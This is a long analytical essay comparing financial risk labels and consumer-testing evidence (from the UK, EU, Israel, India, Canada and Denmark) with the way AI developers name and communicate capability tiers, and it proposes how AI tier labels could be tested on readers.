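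In *Are ‘ineffective’ investing warnings holding your money back?*, written for the consumer group Which?, Thomas explains that some savers have the opposite reaction and ignore the warning completely, so they miss useful information about how much of their money is at stake. Both reactions make sense if the same phrase appears on a fund that owns thousands of companies and on a bet on a single one. The warning is true in both cases, but it can't help anyone choose between them. AI companies similarly tell users that a chatbot can make mistakes, whether the question is about a recipe or a drug dose.

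The industry and the regulator describe the problem differently. Cyprus Mail presents the review as a call for the FCA to change its rules. The FCA's *Risk warnings for mainstream investments* sets out what the regulator expects and lists firms' misconceptions about risk warnings. The FCA hasn't ruled out wider reform, but its list suggests that firms have been adding some warnings that nobody required. This would be understandable, since a company's lawyers are more likely to get into trouble over a missing warning than an unnecessary one.

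The Investment Association's members earn fees when savers move money from bank accounts into funds, so they benefit if warnings become milder, though that doesn't make the finding wrong. It is easier to show that a warning put people off than that they should have invested. Not investing may well cost a long-term saver money, but someone who needs the cash soon was probably right to take the warning seriously. To judge a warning fairly, researchers would have to count both kinds of saver.

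### An exclamation mark in Israel

On March 1, 2010, the Israel Securities Authority ordered certain funds to add a warning mark, "(!)," to their names by the end of the month. According to Bank of Israel's *Selected Research and Policy Analysis Notes*, a fund had to carry the mark if its investment policy set a higher limit for low-rated and unrated bonds than for shares.

A fund that could hold up to 10% in shares and 20% in risky bonds therefore got a mark, but one that could hold 50% in shares and 40% in risky bonds did not. The mark was meant to highlight one risk, and a fund without it could easily be more dangerous overall.

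The change made an unusually good natural experiment, a real event that lets researchers compare similar groups almost as if they had set up a trial. The rule didn't restrict what funds could buy. Investors could already find out about the risk, because an earlier rule required funds to disclose each month whether their risky bonds had exceeded the share limit on any day. The authority ran no publicity campaign, although it issued a press release and several news outlets covered the change. The mark was therefore almost the only new thing for investors, and the unmarked funds served as a control group.

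Mugerman, Steinberg and Wiener (2022), in *The exclamation mark of Cain*, used daily data on the money going into and out of funds. They compared the change in these flows at marked funds with the change at unmarked funds over the same weeks, so news that affected all funds equally would cancel out. They also matched marked funds with similar unmarked funds, in case the two groups had been different from the start.

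Net flows, meaning new money minus withdrawals, fell significantly at the marked funds. In a 2019 working paper with the same title, Mugerman and colleagues covered 761 funds from mid-February to early April 2010. Their main estimates run from 0.57 to 1.02, apparently in percentage points of a fund's assets per trading day. The average fund in the sample was taking in about 0.22% a day. On these figures, a marked fund would have taken in less over ten trading days than a comparable unmarked fund, by about 6% to 10% of its assets.

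Most of the fall came from lower purchases, which dropped by about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points a day in the working paper, while withdrawals changed by only about 0.1. This is plausible because buyers see a fund's name when they are choosing, but existing investors may not look at it again for months. Mugerman and colleagues traced the effect to retail investors, including those who took financial advice. An adviser could have looked up the fund's bond limits long before the mark appeared, so advice hadn't made the mark redundant.

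The results cover only a few weeks, and investors might stop noticing the mark once they are used to it, as many have with "capital at risk." The results also don't establish whether the investors understood the mark. An exclamation mark doesn't show what the danger is, and some people may have avoided a marked bond fund and bought an unmarked fund full of shares instead.

### Why the marked funds took more risk

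The marked funds then took on more of the risk that the regulator had highlighted. Levingston reported for Bloomberg that their junk bond holdings rose significantly and that the researchers left the question of why to future work.

One likely explanation is that the mark had only one level. It depended on what a fund's investment policy allowed, so a fund that could hold 20% in risky bonds carried the same mark whether it held 5% or 20%. After the mark had driven away cautious buyers, a manager could buy more junk bonds without further harming the fund's reputation, and the higher interest might help win some investors back.

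The funds' investors may also have changed. If nervous savers stayed away, the remaining buyers were probably more comfortable with risk, and managers may have taken more risk to suit them. Some managers may also have kept the mark because they already planned to buy more of these bonds. A manager with no such plans could have lowered the fund's limit on these bonds to avoid the mark.

The increase could have happened without any decision to take more risk. Junk bonds can be hard to sell quickly, so a fund that has to repay investors may sell its safer bonds first. If a fund with 100 million shekels holds 20 million in junk bonds and sells 10 million in government bonds to repay investors, its junk share rises from 20% to about 22%. But withdrawals barely changed in the working paper, so this probably explains only a small part of the increase.

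Whatever the reason, the mark influenced buyers without restraining the funds. A regulator could fix this by using several marks based on actual holdings, so that taking more risk always leads to a worse mark. Or it could attach a duty to the mark, such as a cap on risky bonds or a requirement to hold more cash.

AI tiers usually come with duties, an important advantage over the Israeli mark. But a duty that stays constant across a wide tier can have the same weakness. If a developer has to add a fixed set of safeguards when a model reaches High, it has no further reason under the policy to limit the model's dangerous abilities until the model gets close to Critical. OpenAI's requirement for "sufficient" safeguards could avoid this problem, but only if the company requires stronger safeguards for a model near the top of the tier than for one near the bottom.

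A named tier that imposes no duties would probably restrain AI developers even less than the mark restrained Israeli funds. The mark cost the funds money, whereas a High rating for cybersecurity can serve as advertising.

### Fund names that don't match the fund

Fund companies usually choose their funds' names, and those names can strongly affect what investors do. The economist Richard Thaler gives the example of a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which invested in the Caribbean. When President Obama announced in December 2014 that the US would ease restrictions on business with Cuba, the fund's price rose by more than 70%, although the value of its investments hadn't changed.

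Names can also be wrong. In *When Mutual Fund Names Misinform*, Allard, Krakow and Smedts collected the names of 2,126 US share funds from prospectuses filed between 2010 and 2018. Many of these names included a style, such as "growth," "value," "small" or "large." The researchers used each fund's returns to work out how it was actually investing. A "value" fund was probably misnamed if its returns moved with those of fast-growing companies instead of cheap ones.

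They found that 33% of the funds had an inaccurate name at least once. The problem was most common in the last three months of the year, especially among funds that had fallen behind their competitors. The managers seem to have changed strategy to catch up before the year's results were final. On average, the change in strategy didn't work, and the balance between risk and return got worse. Investors were slow to pull back, particularly from funds with "growth" or "value" in their names.

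Some of these mismatches may be innocent, because a cheap stock can become expensive while a fund owns it, but that does not easily explain the year-end pattern.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has regulated some of these words since 2001. A fund whose name includes an asset class, such as bonds, must invest at least 80% of its money in that class. During the study period, funds with "small" or "large" in their names only had to use reasonable definitions of those words, and only a general ban on misleading names covered "growth" and "value." Allard and colleagues found fewer mismatches for size than for growth and value. This fits the idea that a word is more reliable when a rule defines it, although style may also be harder to measure than size. In 2023, the commission extended the 80% requirement to names that suggest investments with particular characteristics, including "growth"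 and "value."

Allard and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Cooper, Gulen and Rau of funds that changed their names between 1994 and 2001. The renamed funds didn't perform any better, but they attracted unusually large amounts of new money, even when their holdings didn't match the new name.

### The words on AI tiers

AI developers also choose most of their tier names themselves, and they don't even share a name for the policies that contain the tiers. Stelling and colleagues list seven titles for this type of document, including "preparedness framework," "responsible scaling policy" and "frontier safety framework." A reader new to the field would struggle to guess that they all serve the same purpose.

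Someone unfamiliar with the scale should be able to tell from a tier's name alone what harm it refers to and which end of the scale means more risk.

| Name | Could a stranger tell the harm? | Could a stranger tell the direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 | No | Probably not |
| Anthropic: four described thresholds | Yes | They don't form one scale |
| OpenAI: High and Critical | Only roughly, from the area, such as "cyber" | Yes, with both names in view |
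| Google DeepMind: Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Only roughly, from the area | Not from "Tracked" alone |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | No | There is only one level |

"AI Safety Level 3" is the most confusing label about whether a higher number means more or less danger. The number refers to the strength of the safeguards, which Anthropic increases when a model becomes more dangerous, but people could reasonably assume that a model with a higher safety level is safer. If a headline reports that a model has moved from level 2 to level 3, one reader may feel relieved and another alarmed, and both would be partly right.

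The order of OpenAI's labels is obvious, but "High" is the lower of the two levels, and a person who hears it alone might think it is the top. It is also short for high capability, which sounds like praise. An advertisement could use the phrase "high cyber capability", even though it means that the model could help attackers cause severe damage.

The word "Critical" also means different things at different companies. At OpenAI, it is a step above High. Google DeepMind uses it for any level with a heightened risk of severe harm, which seems closer to OpenAI's High. The same model might therefore be High under one framework and Critical under the other. The word alone doesn't show this difference, whereas a British saver comparing a 6 out of 7 with a 6 out of 10 can see that the scales differ.

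In finance, "systemic risk" means the danger that one failing bank will bring down others. The EU AI Act uses the term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, including harm to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act also has a "high-risk" category for certain uses of AI. An ordinary reader can't tell from the names that one term applies to models and the other to uses, and might wonder which is worse.

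Anthropic's four thresholds explain the harm best because they are descriptions instead of names. But they are too long for a headline or a conversation, so other people will shorten them. The threshold for basic weapons help could become "the bioweapons threshold," which sounds more alarming than the definition, or "the first CBRN threshold," which uses an industry abbreviation most people won't understand (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

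Clear tier names would not fix vague duties. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. A reader could understand why a model is in the top tier without knowing what the company will do about it.

### Three ways to choose a name

The simplest option is to state the harm in plain words, such as "can help people with basic training make known chemical weapons." A layperson can understand this, and it is harder to soften than a label such as "tracked," though a developer could still replace "help people make weapons" with "provide uplift in sensitive domains." The statement could also scare people away from ordinary uses, much as "capital at risk" puts off some savers. This is more likely if the statement describes the model without its safeguards but the public uses only the protected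 version.

A number with a fixed public meaning is easier to compare and harder to soften. This works only if developers can't revise the definition and everyone uses the same scale, since a fund with a volatility of 13% can be rated 4, 5 or 6 depending on the scheme. The label should show the top of the scale, as in "3 out of 4," and explain that higher means more dangerous. Each type of harm would need its own number, because an average could hide a serious cyber threat if the score for weapons was low. Even then, a newcomer couldn't learn from the number alone what could go wrong.

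The remaining option is for someone other than the developer to choose the name. Israel's regulator did this with its exclamation mark, and India's regulator sets the risk labels for mutual funds, though it has changed them several times. An outside body has no model to sell and can make every company use "critical" in the same way. But it may have its own goals. The UK regulator chose its milder name at the request of respondents and as part of a government-backed effort to get more people to invest. A government that wants to attract AI companies could face the same pressure to choose a reassuring word.

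These approaches work better together. An outside body could set a number for each type of harm and write one plain sentence for each level. For a model with abilities like those OpenAI attributed to Astra, the label might read: "Cyberattacks: 4 out of 4, where 4 is the most dangerous. Without safeguards, this model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own." The outside body should publish its reasons for changing the wording, and the developer should have to use the label exactly as written. The developer could describe its safeguards in a separate sentence underneath, so that readers don't confuse what the model can do with how well the company protects it.

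## Testing what readers understand and when a label reassures them falsely

An outside body can word a label carefully and readers may still misunderstand it. To find out, researchers have to show people the label and ask them questions, and the result depends heavily on which questions they ask. For example, with a property fund that scores 4 out of 10 in the UK, a test could check four abilities:

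- Reading the number: does a saver know which end of the scale is riskier and roughly where a 4 falls?
- Ranking two products: can the saver tell that a fund with a 6 is riskier?
- Knowing what the number omits: does the saver realize that a 4 doesn't show how long withdrawals could be suspended?
- Choosing better: would someone who needs the money next year pick a different fund?

A saver can read and rank the scores perfectly and still put next year's house deposit into the property fund.

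### Reading and ranking scores

Before the EU chose the SRI's design, the European Commission paid for a test of ways to show risk. London Economics' *Consumer testing study of the possible new format and content* (2015) covers two rounds of online surveys, each with about 7,500 people in ten countries. All participants made or shared the financial decisions in their household.

The first round compared three formats. One was a simple row of numbers from 1 to 7, much like the SRRI. Another was a vertical five-point scale modeled on energy labels. The third showed an overall score along with separate five-point scales for market, credit and liquidity risk. London Economics assigned the formats at random and counted the correct answers:

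| Task | Simple 1 to 7 scale | Energy-label scale | Overall score with separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a product's risk is low, medium or high | 74% | 73% | 58% |
| Pick the riskier of two products | 74% | 66% | 63% |
| Pick the product with the higher risk that its manufacturer can't pay | 39% | 36% | 45% |
| Pick the product that is more likely to be hard to cash in early | 39% | 37% | 40% |

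The separate scales helped a little with the question about manufacturers that can't pay, the risk that hurt buyers of Lehman notes, but they made the overall risk harder to read. Only 34% of people who saw an insurance product rated 2 out of 5 in this format correctly called it low risk, and many of the others called it medium. Across all three formats, more people answered each of the last two questions wrongly than correctly.

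The simple scale had seven points and the energy-label scale had five, but the two also looked different, so the test can't show whether the extra points helped. The FCA cited behavioral testing when it chose ten points instead of seven for the CCI score. A longer scale might plausibly help by putting more distance between similar products. In the second round, London Economics showed people complete key information documents and again asked which of two products was riskier. When the products scored 4 and 5, only 48% answered correctly, compared with 58% and 63% for the other two pairs. Funds with volatilities of 8% and 13% score 4 and 5 on the SRRI but 4 and 6 on the CCI scale. The added distance depends on where the boundaries fall, since funds at 5.5% and 8.5% both score 4 on either scale.

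Ranking more than two products is much harder. In an experiment for the Association of British Insurers, a trade body, Driver, Chater and colleagues tested 29 document designs on 2,772 people in 2008 and another 23 combinations of designs on 2,036 people in 2009 (*Helping Consumers Understand Investment Risk*, 2010). Each person looked at documents for five funds, from a fixed rate bond to a high-risk emerging markets fund.

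In 2008 only 11% of people put the five funds in the right order of risk, though guessing among the 120 possible orders would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. In almost every case, the overall risk rating alone would have given them the right order. However, Driver and colleagues asked about the chance of having less than the original investment after two years, and some people may not have realized that the rating could help them answer.

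Pictures of a scale generally worked better than text. It is less clear whether the scale should use words or numbers. The best design from 2008 had six points described in words, and the results got weaker when Driver and colleagues replaced the words with numbers or changed the six points to seven. But the seven-point numbered scale that CESR had proposed for the SRRI did best at helping people match funds to investors. Only about 100 people saw each design, which gives a margin of error of around ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so small differences between designs may be due to chance.

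A smaller experiment also supports simple indicators. De Goeij, Van Campenhout and Subotic (2018), in *Improving index mutual fund risk perception*, surveyed 244 university students about the risk section of the European fund document. Both the format and the students' financial literacy affected how accurately they judged risk. De Goeij and colleagues concluded that a simpler indicator could help investors whatever their financial literacy. They also found signs that literacy matters less when the format is simpler, but this effect was weak. However, students may be more used to reading charts and answering test questions than most people who buy funds.

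Using the same design everywhere may matter as much as choosing a good one. In 2009 Driver and colleagues found that people who saw a different design for each of five funds picked the most suitable fund about 3% less often than people who saw only text. When people saw a single picture design throughout, even the three weakest designs raised the success rate by 13% on average. Mixing several versions of the same six-point scale also made people's answers worse. A business that compares OpenAI's High with Google DeepMind's Critical faces a similar mix of designs, and may do no better than if both companies had written a plain paragraph.

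### What readers think the score covers

People can also judge the same risk differently when it appears in a different format. *Financial disclosure, risk perception and investment choices* (Gentile, Linciano and colleagues, 2015), published by the Italian financial regulator Consob, tested this on 254 investors. They were given three information sheets and asked which one described the riskiest product, not knowing that all three described the same bond. One sheet had a single risk score, another listed detailed risk figures and the third had what-if scenarios.

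Only about 1% of the investors said the risks on the three sheets were similar. About 63% rated the sheet with the scenarios as the riskiest, 15% chose the detailed figures and 7% chose the single score. The question may have encouraged people to look for a difference, and the scenarios used different information from the other two sheets. But Gentile and colleagues also compared two sheets that presented the same information about another bond, and only 11% of the investors said those risks were similar.

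The investors later ranked four sheets by risk. Between 30% and 41% placed the sheets with detailed figures correctly, compared with 16% to 17% for the sheets with scenarios. Gentile and colleagues left the single score out of this ranking, so these results are not evidence that detailed figures work better than a score.

AI developers, too, often describe the same risk in several formats. A company might announce a tier in a blog post and describe a possible attack in a long risk report. If people react as the Italian investors did, those who read only the blog post could judge the model's danger very differently from those who read only the report.

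Some readers also seem to treat low risk as no risk. In its second round, London Economics asked whether investors could lose money if the manufacturer was unable to pay. The correct answer for most of the products was yes. Among people who saw the simple score, 67% answered correctly, compared with 61% of those who saw a separate scale meant to draw attention to the risk of default. The share fell to 51% for a fund that the separate scale marked as having a low risk of default. London Economics suggests that people may have taken "low" to mean no risk. But about a quarter of the people who saw the separate scale gave no answer, so they may have been confused instead of reassured.

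Asking people which label they prefer may not show which one they understand best. When London Economics had people compare the risk sections of two documents, people chose the section with separate scales most often and the one with a simple score least often. But they did best overall on questions with right answers when they used the simple score. People may feel better informed when they see more detail, whether or not they can use it.

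Readers' confidence is also a poor guide to how well they understand a label. People who rated their financial knowledge highly but failed a short quiz got 40% of the second-round questions right, compared with 46% for everyone else. Gentile and colleagues found that investors who hesitated less were generally more likely to rank the risks wrongly. An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that business buyers or officials will understand its tiers just because they work with technology and say the wording is clear.

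Tests should also report uncertain answers separately from wrong ones. Swedish participants got 52% of the second-round questions right and French participants got 39%, but French participants were also the most likely to say that the answer was not clear from the document. Someone who knows that they can't answer a question from the label is probably more likely to look for more information than someone who is confidently wrong.

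### Choosing well and choosing by the number

The most worrying result in the Commission's study came when London Economics asked people which of two products would suit them better if they wanted a low-risk investment but might need their money back after a year. Only about 25% chose correctly, whereas random picks would have been right half the time. Another 46% chose wrongly, and the rest gave no answer.

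For an investor who might leave early, the more suitable product always had the higher risk score. London Economics suggests that people gave the risk level a lot of weight and didn't take the holding period into account. When the imaginary investor could hold the product for the full recommended period, 49% chose correctly. Every document in the test had a score, so the study can't show how people would have chosen without one. But it does show that people can choose badly even with a correct score and a written explanation of the holding period.

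Driver and colleagues described five imaginary investors, including a 19-year-old graduate and a financially secure person in their late forties, and asked people to rank the five funds for each one. People could earn a small reward for correct answers. The researchers compared the rankings with those of 16 financial advisers.

In 2008, people's first choice matched the advisers' first choice between 18% and 49% of the time, depending on the investor. Guessing would have matched 20% of the time. Compared with text alone, CESR's seven-point scale improved the rankings in 2009 by as much as a 27.5% increase in financial literacy would have. The advisers may not always have been right, but they gave the researchers a standard that didn't depend on each person's own finances.

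A later test found that people can choose reasonably well without understanding much. DevStat's *Consumer testing services* (2020) reports this online test, conducted for the European Commission with 7,684 people in five countries. It compared ways of showing past and possible future performance, not risk scores. Only 10% of participants correctly understood the information about probabilities, but documents that included it helped people identify products by their features. Across all versions, two-thirds of participants chose the best product.

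People may have noticed that one product's bad outcome looked worse than another's without knowing what the probability next to it meant. This shortcut works as long as the better product also looks better. Picking the lower risk score works in the same way, but it can fail when someone needs the money after a year. A label could therefore pass a test made up only of easy questions about choices and still mislead people in less common situations.

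### A green light on a risky investment

*Traffic light labels can give a false sense of security*, from the Technical University of Munich, describes the clearest experiment on false reassurance, in which Larissa Drescher, Jutta Roosen and Stéphan Marette ran two surveys of 250 Germans each. Participants chose several times between two investments, and also between two frozen pizzas.

The investments differed in how easily people could get out of them, whether the state guaranteed them against a total loss, and their possible returns. Bar charts showed the chance of getting back, for example, €90, €110 or €130 from €100. Participants made some choices using only this information, and others with a colored light added for each of the three features. The color for returns depended only on the average return.

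In an invented example, two investments each cost €100. Investment A pays back either €102 or €106 with equal chances, for an average of €104. Investment B pays back either €70 or €146 with equal chances, for an average of €108. If green means an average above €105, B gets a green label and A doesn't. The color is correct, but someone who buys B has a one in two chance of losing €30, while someone who buys A can't lose money.

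Without the traffic lights, people were put off by products with a wide spread of possible returns. Once a light showed the average return, they became more willing to buy them, even though the charts still showed the same spread. Roosen, a professor at TUM, calls this a halo effect, in which one good feature leads people to pay less attention to everything else. Similarly, an organic label strongly influenced people's choice of pizza at first, but mattered less when the researchers added traffic lights for nutrients.

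The color in this experiment marked return, not risk, so the study doesn't show that a low risk score makes people reckless. It also measured only what people chose, and some may have understood the risk and decided that the higher average return was worth it. But the charts already showed the returns, so the light added no information that would justify taking more risk. Summarizing the returns with a color was enough to weaken people's reaction to the risk.

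In the focus groups that accompanied the Commission's surveys, some people suggested coloring the risk score green and red. Others pointed out that red could look like a danger warning even when a higher risk suited the investor. The designers kept neutral colors for the second round.

An AI tier could produce a halo in the same way. Suppose a model has a low risk tier for biological weapons but gives wrong answers about drug doses and leaks private data when someone tricks it. A hospital that sees the low tier might check less carefully for those two problems. The tier would be correct, just as the green light was, but it wouldn't cover the problems most likely to harm the hospital's patients.

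### What sales can and can't show

Surveys have an obvious weakness because they make people look at the label. Driver and colleagues kept each document on the screen for at least 15 seconds, but many real buyers will spend less time on it or never open it. In the Commission's second round, about 17% of people admitted they were not at all likely to read the document before buying, and the true figure is probably higher.

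Data on real purchases solve this problem, because they show what people do with their own money when nobody tells them to read anything. But these data show only that people noticed a label, not that they understood it, as with the exclamation mark on Israeli funds.

London Economics also tested an exclamation mark, placing it in one version of the document next to the score of a product that was riskier for anyone who cashed in early. People who saw the mark were no better at recognizing that they could lose money by cashing in early than people who saw the score alone. The two marks warned of different dangers, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how a symbol could affect sales without teaching people much about the risk.

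Sales can also stay the same when a label works well. If everyone who buys an emerging markets fund already accepts that it could lose half its value, a clear warning won't change their decision. And a wrong label can still attract money, as Morningstar's credit quality classes did for bond funds that held riskier bonds than they reported.

Researchers can learn more by tracking where savers put their money. Savers who avoid a marked bond fund probably understood something about the risk if they choose a safer fund, but probably reacted only to the mark if they choose an unmarked fund with a higher chance of loss. Tracking these choices requires data on individual customers, which fund companies and platforms have but researchers often don't.

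Sales of AI models would be at least as hard to interpret. Business customers who left after a model reached a higher tier might be worried about its abilities or might dislike the new safeguards. Other customers might want a model because of its high tier. In the British experiment, people saw the high-risk fund as both the riskiest and the most appealing of the five.

### When "threshold not reached" sounds like "safe"

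A company's statement that a model has not reached a threshold can be true in very different situations. The model may have done badly on every test, even with good tools and hundreds of attempts. Its score may have been just under the threshold, like Anthropic's estimate of how much AI had sped up its own progress. Or the testers may have given the model one attempt and no tools, and learned very little.

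How much the statement should reassure readers depends on how well the tests find dangerous models. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and that the tests never flag a harmless one. Thorough tests catch nine of the dangerous models, so one of the 91 unflagged models is dangerous, or about 1%. Weak tests catch only two, so eight of the 98 unflagged models are dangerous, or about 8%. The developer would describe unflagged models in the same words in both cases, but after weak tests an unflagged model is almost as likely to be dangerous as it was before testing.

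Most readers won't do this calculation, and the financial evidence suggests that some will take "not reached" to mean "no danger." If London Economics is right, people made a similar mistake when they saw a low risk of default. "Not reached" may be even easier to misread because it sounds as if the model has passed a test, whereas "low" still implies some risk.

European fund documents have long had to state that the lowest risk category is not risk-free. An AI label could include a similar sentence, such as "Our tests did not find this ability, but they could have missed it." If the same sentence appears on every model, though, readers may ignore it, as many ignore "capital at risk." A sentence based on the actual tests would be more useful, such as "We gave the model one attempt at each task, and it might do better with more."

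A longer explanation could create its own problems. In the Commission's second round, about two-thirds of people understood that a "1 in 10 chance" of a worse result meant a 10% probability, but only 53% recognized that it also meant a 9 in 10 chance of a better one. When a document gave no probabilities, about three-quarters of people still judged some scenarios to be more likely than others. Readers of an AI label might similarly take a described attack as a prediction unless the label indicates roughly how likely the attack is.

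### A reader test for AI tiers

A developer or regulator could test an AI label before anyone has to rely on it. Tests of financial risk labels are a good starting point, but people may react differently to cyberattacks than to losses on their savings, so the test has to use AI labels and realistic decisions about AI.

The test would describe an imaginary model in three ways. One group of readers would see the developer's usual wording, such as "below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity." A second group would see a number with an explanation, such as "Cyberattacks: 2 out of 4, where 4 is the most dangerous. In our tests, this model could not break into well-protected systems on its own." A third group would see a plain description of the test results with no tier. All three groups would also get a short summary of how the developer tested the model and how often the model makes mistakes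 in ordinary use.

| Ability | Question | Right answer | The label fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the tier | Is a model at the next level up more dangerous or less dangerous? | More dangerous | Fewer than 90% answer correctly |
| Ranking two models | Another model is one level higher for cyberattacks. Which model could help an attacker more? | The other model | Fewer than 80% answer correctly |
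| Knowing what the tier omits | Does a low cyber tier mean that the model gives reliable medical advice? | No | More than 10% say yes |
| Understanding "not reached" | Have the tests proved that the model can't help with a serious cyberattack? | No | More than 10% say yes |
| Choosing better | You need help understanding a prescription. One model has a lower cyber tier, but the other makes far fewer medical mistakes. Which would you use? | The model with fewer medical mistakes | Fewer people answer correctly than in the group that saw no tier |

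The pass marks are matters of judgment. With the best format in the Commission's first round, 74% of people correctly picked the riskier of two products, so 80% is demanding but probably achievable on a scale with only four levels. The 10% limits are stricter because those mistakes could lead someone to trust a dangerous model. Readers who say they can't tell would count as a separate group, and a large number of them would mean the label is unclear.

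The prescription question has the same feature that misled so many people in the Commission's study, where the less suitable product had the lower score. Business buyers and officials would need questions based on choices from their own work. A buyer could be asked which of two models to connect to a company's internal network. An official could be asked which of two models to inspect when there is time for only one. Both models would be below the threshold, but one developer would have tested thoroughly and the other would have made little effort. The official should pick the model with the weak tests.

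To measure false reassurance directly, the researchers would also vary the evidence. Half of each group would read that testers gave the model good tools and 100 attempts at each task. The other half would read that the model had no tools and only one attempt at each. Everyone would then say whether they would let the model work on a company's network without further checks.

Suppose 70% of readers who see no tier say yes after the thorough tests and 40% after the weak ones. The gap of 30 percentage points shows that these readers are paying attention to the evidence. Among readers who see "below the Critical threshold," 75% say yes after the thorough tests and 65% after the weak ones. The gap shrinks to 10 points because the label has made people much more willing to trust a poorly tested model. The label should fail if the gap shrinks by more than chance can explain, even if readers answer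 every question about the scale correctly.

Three descriptions and two levels of testing would make six groups. With a thousand people in each, researchers could detect a change of about six points in the gap. The total of 6,000 is smaller than either round of the Commission's surveys. Thousands of officials or corporate buyers would be hard to find, and with 150 of them, an error rate of 10% would have a margin of about five points either way. Researchers could interview some of these readers about how they reached their answers.

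All groups should take the test at the same time. When Driver and colleagues repeated one of their questions about finding a figure in a document with different people a year later, the share of correct answers for comparable designs rose from 24% to 41%. The 2008 financial crisis came between the two rounds, and people's financial literacy had improved. If a company tested its old label before a major AI incident and its new one afterward, it could easily credit the new wording for what people had learned from the news.

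The researchers should also check for needless alarm by asking people whether they would use the model to plan meals or write a letter. If far more people refuse after seeing the tier than after reading the plain description, the label is deterring them from uses unrelated to the risks it covers. A separate trial could put the label on an ordinary sign-up page and record how many visitors open it, since a clear label can't help people who never see it.

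A developer that writes its own questions can make them easy, so an outside body should set and publish the questions and pass marks before the test begins. If a label fails, the developer should rewrite it and test it on new readers, because anyone who has already taken the test will know what to look for.

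## Updating tiers and revising the scale

Even a label that readers understand can go out of date, either because the product's measured risk changes or because a regulator or developer revises the scale. A revision gives many products new tiers although nothing about them has changed. A saver whose fund drops from 6 to 4 can't tell from the number whether the fund's risk or the scale has changed.

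### Four months outside the old class

Under the SRRI rules, a fund's score changes only if its volatility has been outside the old band at every weekly or monthly reading for four months. Suppose a fund with a score of 5 spends 16 weeks above 15%, the top of its band, and then has one reading of 14.9%. The count starts again, and the score stays at 5. If the readings fall into more than one new band, the fund gets the score for the most frequent one. A guide by AFG (2012), the French association of fund managers, uses a 17-week period.

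CESR wanted to prevent changes that came only from sampling error or from a fund hovering around a boundary. The wait doesn't apply when the manager decides to change the fund's strategy. The manager then has to reclassify the fund and update the document promptly. Managers also have to keep their calculations for at least five years, so a supervisor can check whether they changed a score on time.

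The SRI changes more easily than the SRRI. The manufacturer has to update it once the published score is no longer the most common one over four months. If a fund with a score of 4 spends ten of 17 weeks in class 5 and seven in class 4, its SRI rises to 5, whereas under the SRRI's rule the score would stay at 4.

The Covid crash of early 2020 pushed many funds over a boundary at once. In June, a fund data company warned that up to 40% of UCITS funds would soon have to reissue their documents. It had found nearly 1,200 share classes (versions of a fund with different fees or currencies) whose calculated score had differed from the published one for at least ten consecutive weeks. More than 700 were within three weeks of the deadline. The company sells document production, so it had a reason to emphasize the workload, and its 40% figure was a forecast.

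The new scores also arrived late. Markets crashed in March, so most of the affected funds couldn't change their scores until about July, when share prices had recovered much of their losses. Someone who bought just before the crash saw the old, lower score. In the UK, the crash weeks dropped out of the five-year window in spring 2025, so scores could fall again.

### India's monthly review

India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires much more frequent reviews. Under its *Product Labeling in Mutual Fund schemes* (2020), fund companies must work out each fund's risk level every month and publish it within ten days of the month's end. If the level changes, the company must tell investors by email or text message. Each annual report must also include a table with the fund's level at the start and end of the year and the number of changes in between. Without that number, readers of the table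 couldn't tell if a fund had moved from "Moderate" to "High" and back during the year.

Monthly reviews make sense in India because the level depends mostly on what the fund owns on the last day of the month, not on five years of prices. In one of SEBI's examples, a bond fund scores 3.5 for credit risk, 3 for interest rate risk and 4.8 for liquidity risk. The average of about 3.8 would make the fund "Moderately High." But SEBI uses the liquidity score instead when it is above the average, so the fund is "High." If the manager sells the bonds that are hardest to trade, the level can fall the next month.

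A known review date also makes the review easier to game. A manager could sell risky bonds on the last day of the month and buy them back the next day, and the yearly table would show no change. This is expensive when the bonds are hard to trade, but a developer could easily do something similar by removing a model's tools for the week of its review.

### Canada's fixed bands

Canada's regulators set volatility bands for fund ratings in 2016 and had managers rate funds by comparing ten years of returns with those bands. The regulators argued that volatility over ten years was stable enough for the bands to stay fixed. Fund Library's *Problems arise with fund risk ratings* (2019) reports that over the next three years, the average fund dropped a band in 18 of the 34 fund categories with a long enough record. The average natural resources fund, for example, moved from High to Medium-to-High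 as its volatility fell from 22% to 17.5%.

Fund Library attributes this to calm markets. The ten-year window probably mattered too, because the period to May 2016 included the 2008 crash and the period to mid-2019 did not.

Managers could rate a fund above its band, and one gave a global share fund a High rating when its volatility of 10.4% called for Low-to-Medium. Most managers, though, lowered a fund's rating when the formula put it in a lower band. In the first half of 2019, more than 145 funds got a lower rating and five got a higher one. Ratings also became harder to compare because managers used their discretion unevenly. Nine US share funds rated Medium were more volatile than the average US share fund rated High.

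The UK has now also chosen a ten-year window and fixed bands. The Covid crash will drop out of that window in 2030, and scores may then drift down as they did in Canada.

If regulators let the bands move with the market instead, a fund's score would show only how it ranks against other funds. In a crash, every fund could become more dangerous and still keep its score. Some AI policies have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk relative to competitors.

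### From colors to a dial in India

India's first fund labels, in 2013, used blue for low risk, yellow for medium and brown for high. The colors had no obvious order. In 2015 SEBI replaced them with a five-level dial, and the 2020 rules added a sixth level, "Very High," from January 2021.

The sixth level separates share funds from most bond funds, but it doesn't separate share funds by risk. The formula gives every share at least 5 points each for company size, volatility and trading cost, and any fund that averages above 5 is "Very High," the top level. A fund that owns only steady, easily traded shares, with 90% in large companies and 10% in mid-sized ones, averages 5.07 and gets that label. A fund of volatile small companies whose shares are expensive to trade could average 8 and would get the same label.

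Share funds that changed from "High" to "Very High" on January 1, 2021, did so only because the regulator had added a level to the scale. A saver in one of these funds might reasonably have thought that the manager was taking new risks.

### Why Denmark dropped its colors

Denmark sorted all retail investments into green, yellow and red by risk and complexity. Firms objected from the beginning. In *Denmark’s new retail risk labels 'too broad and inflexible'*, market participants complained that three categories were too few to help investors and would hurt business in structured products. They had an obvious commercial interest, but three categories do group very different products together.

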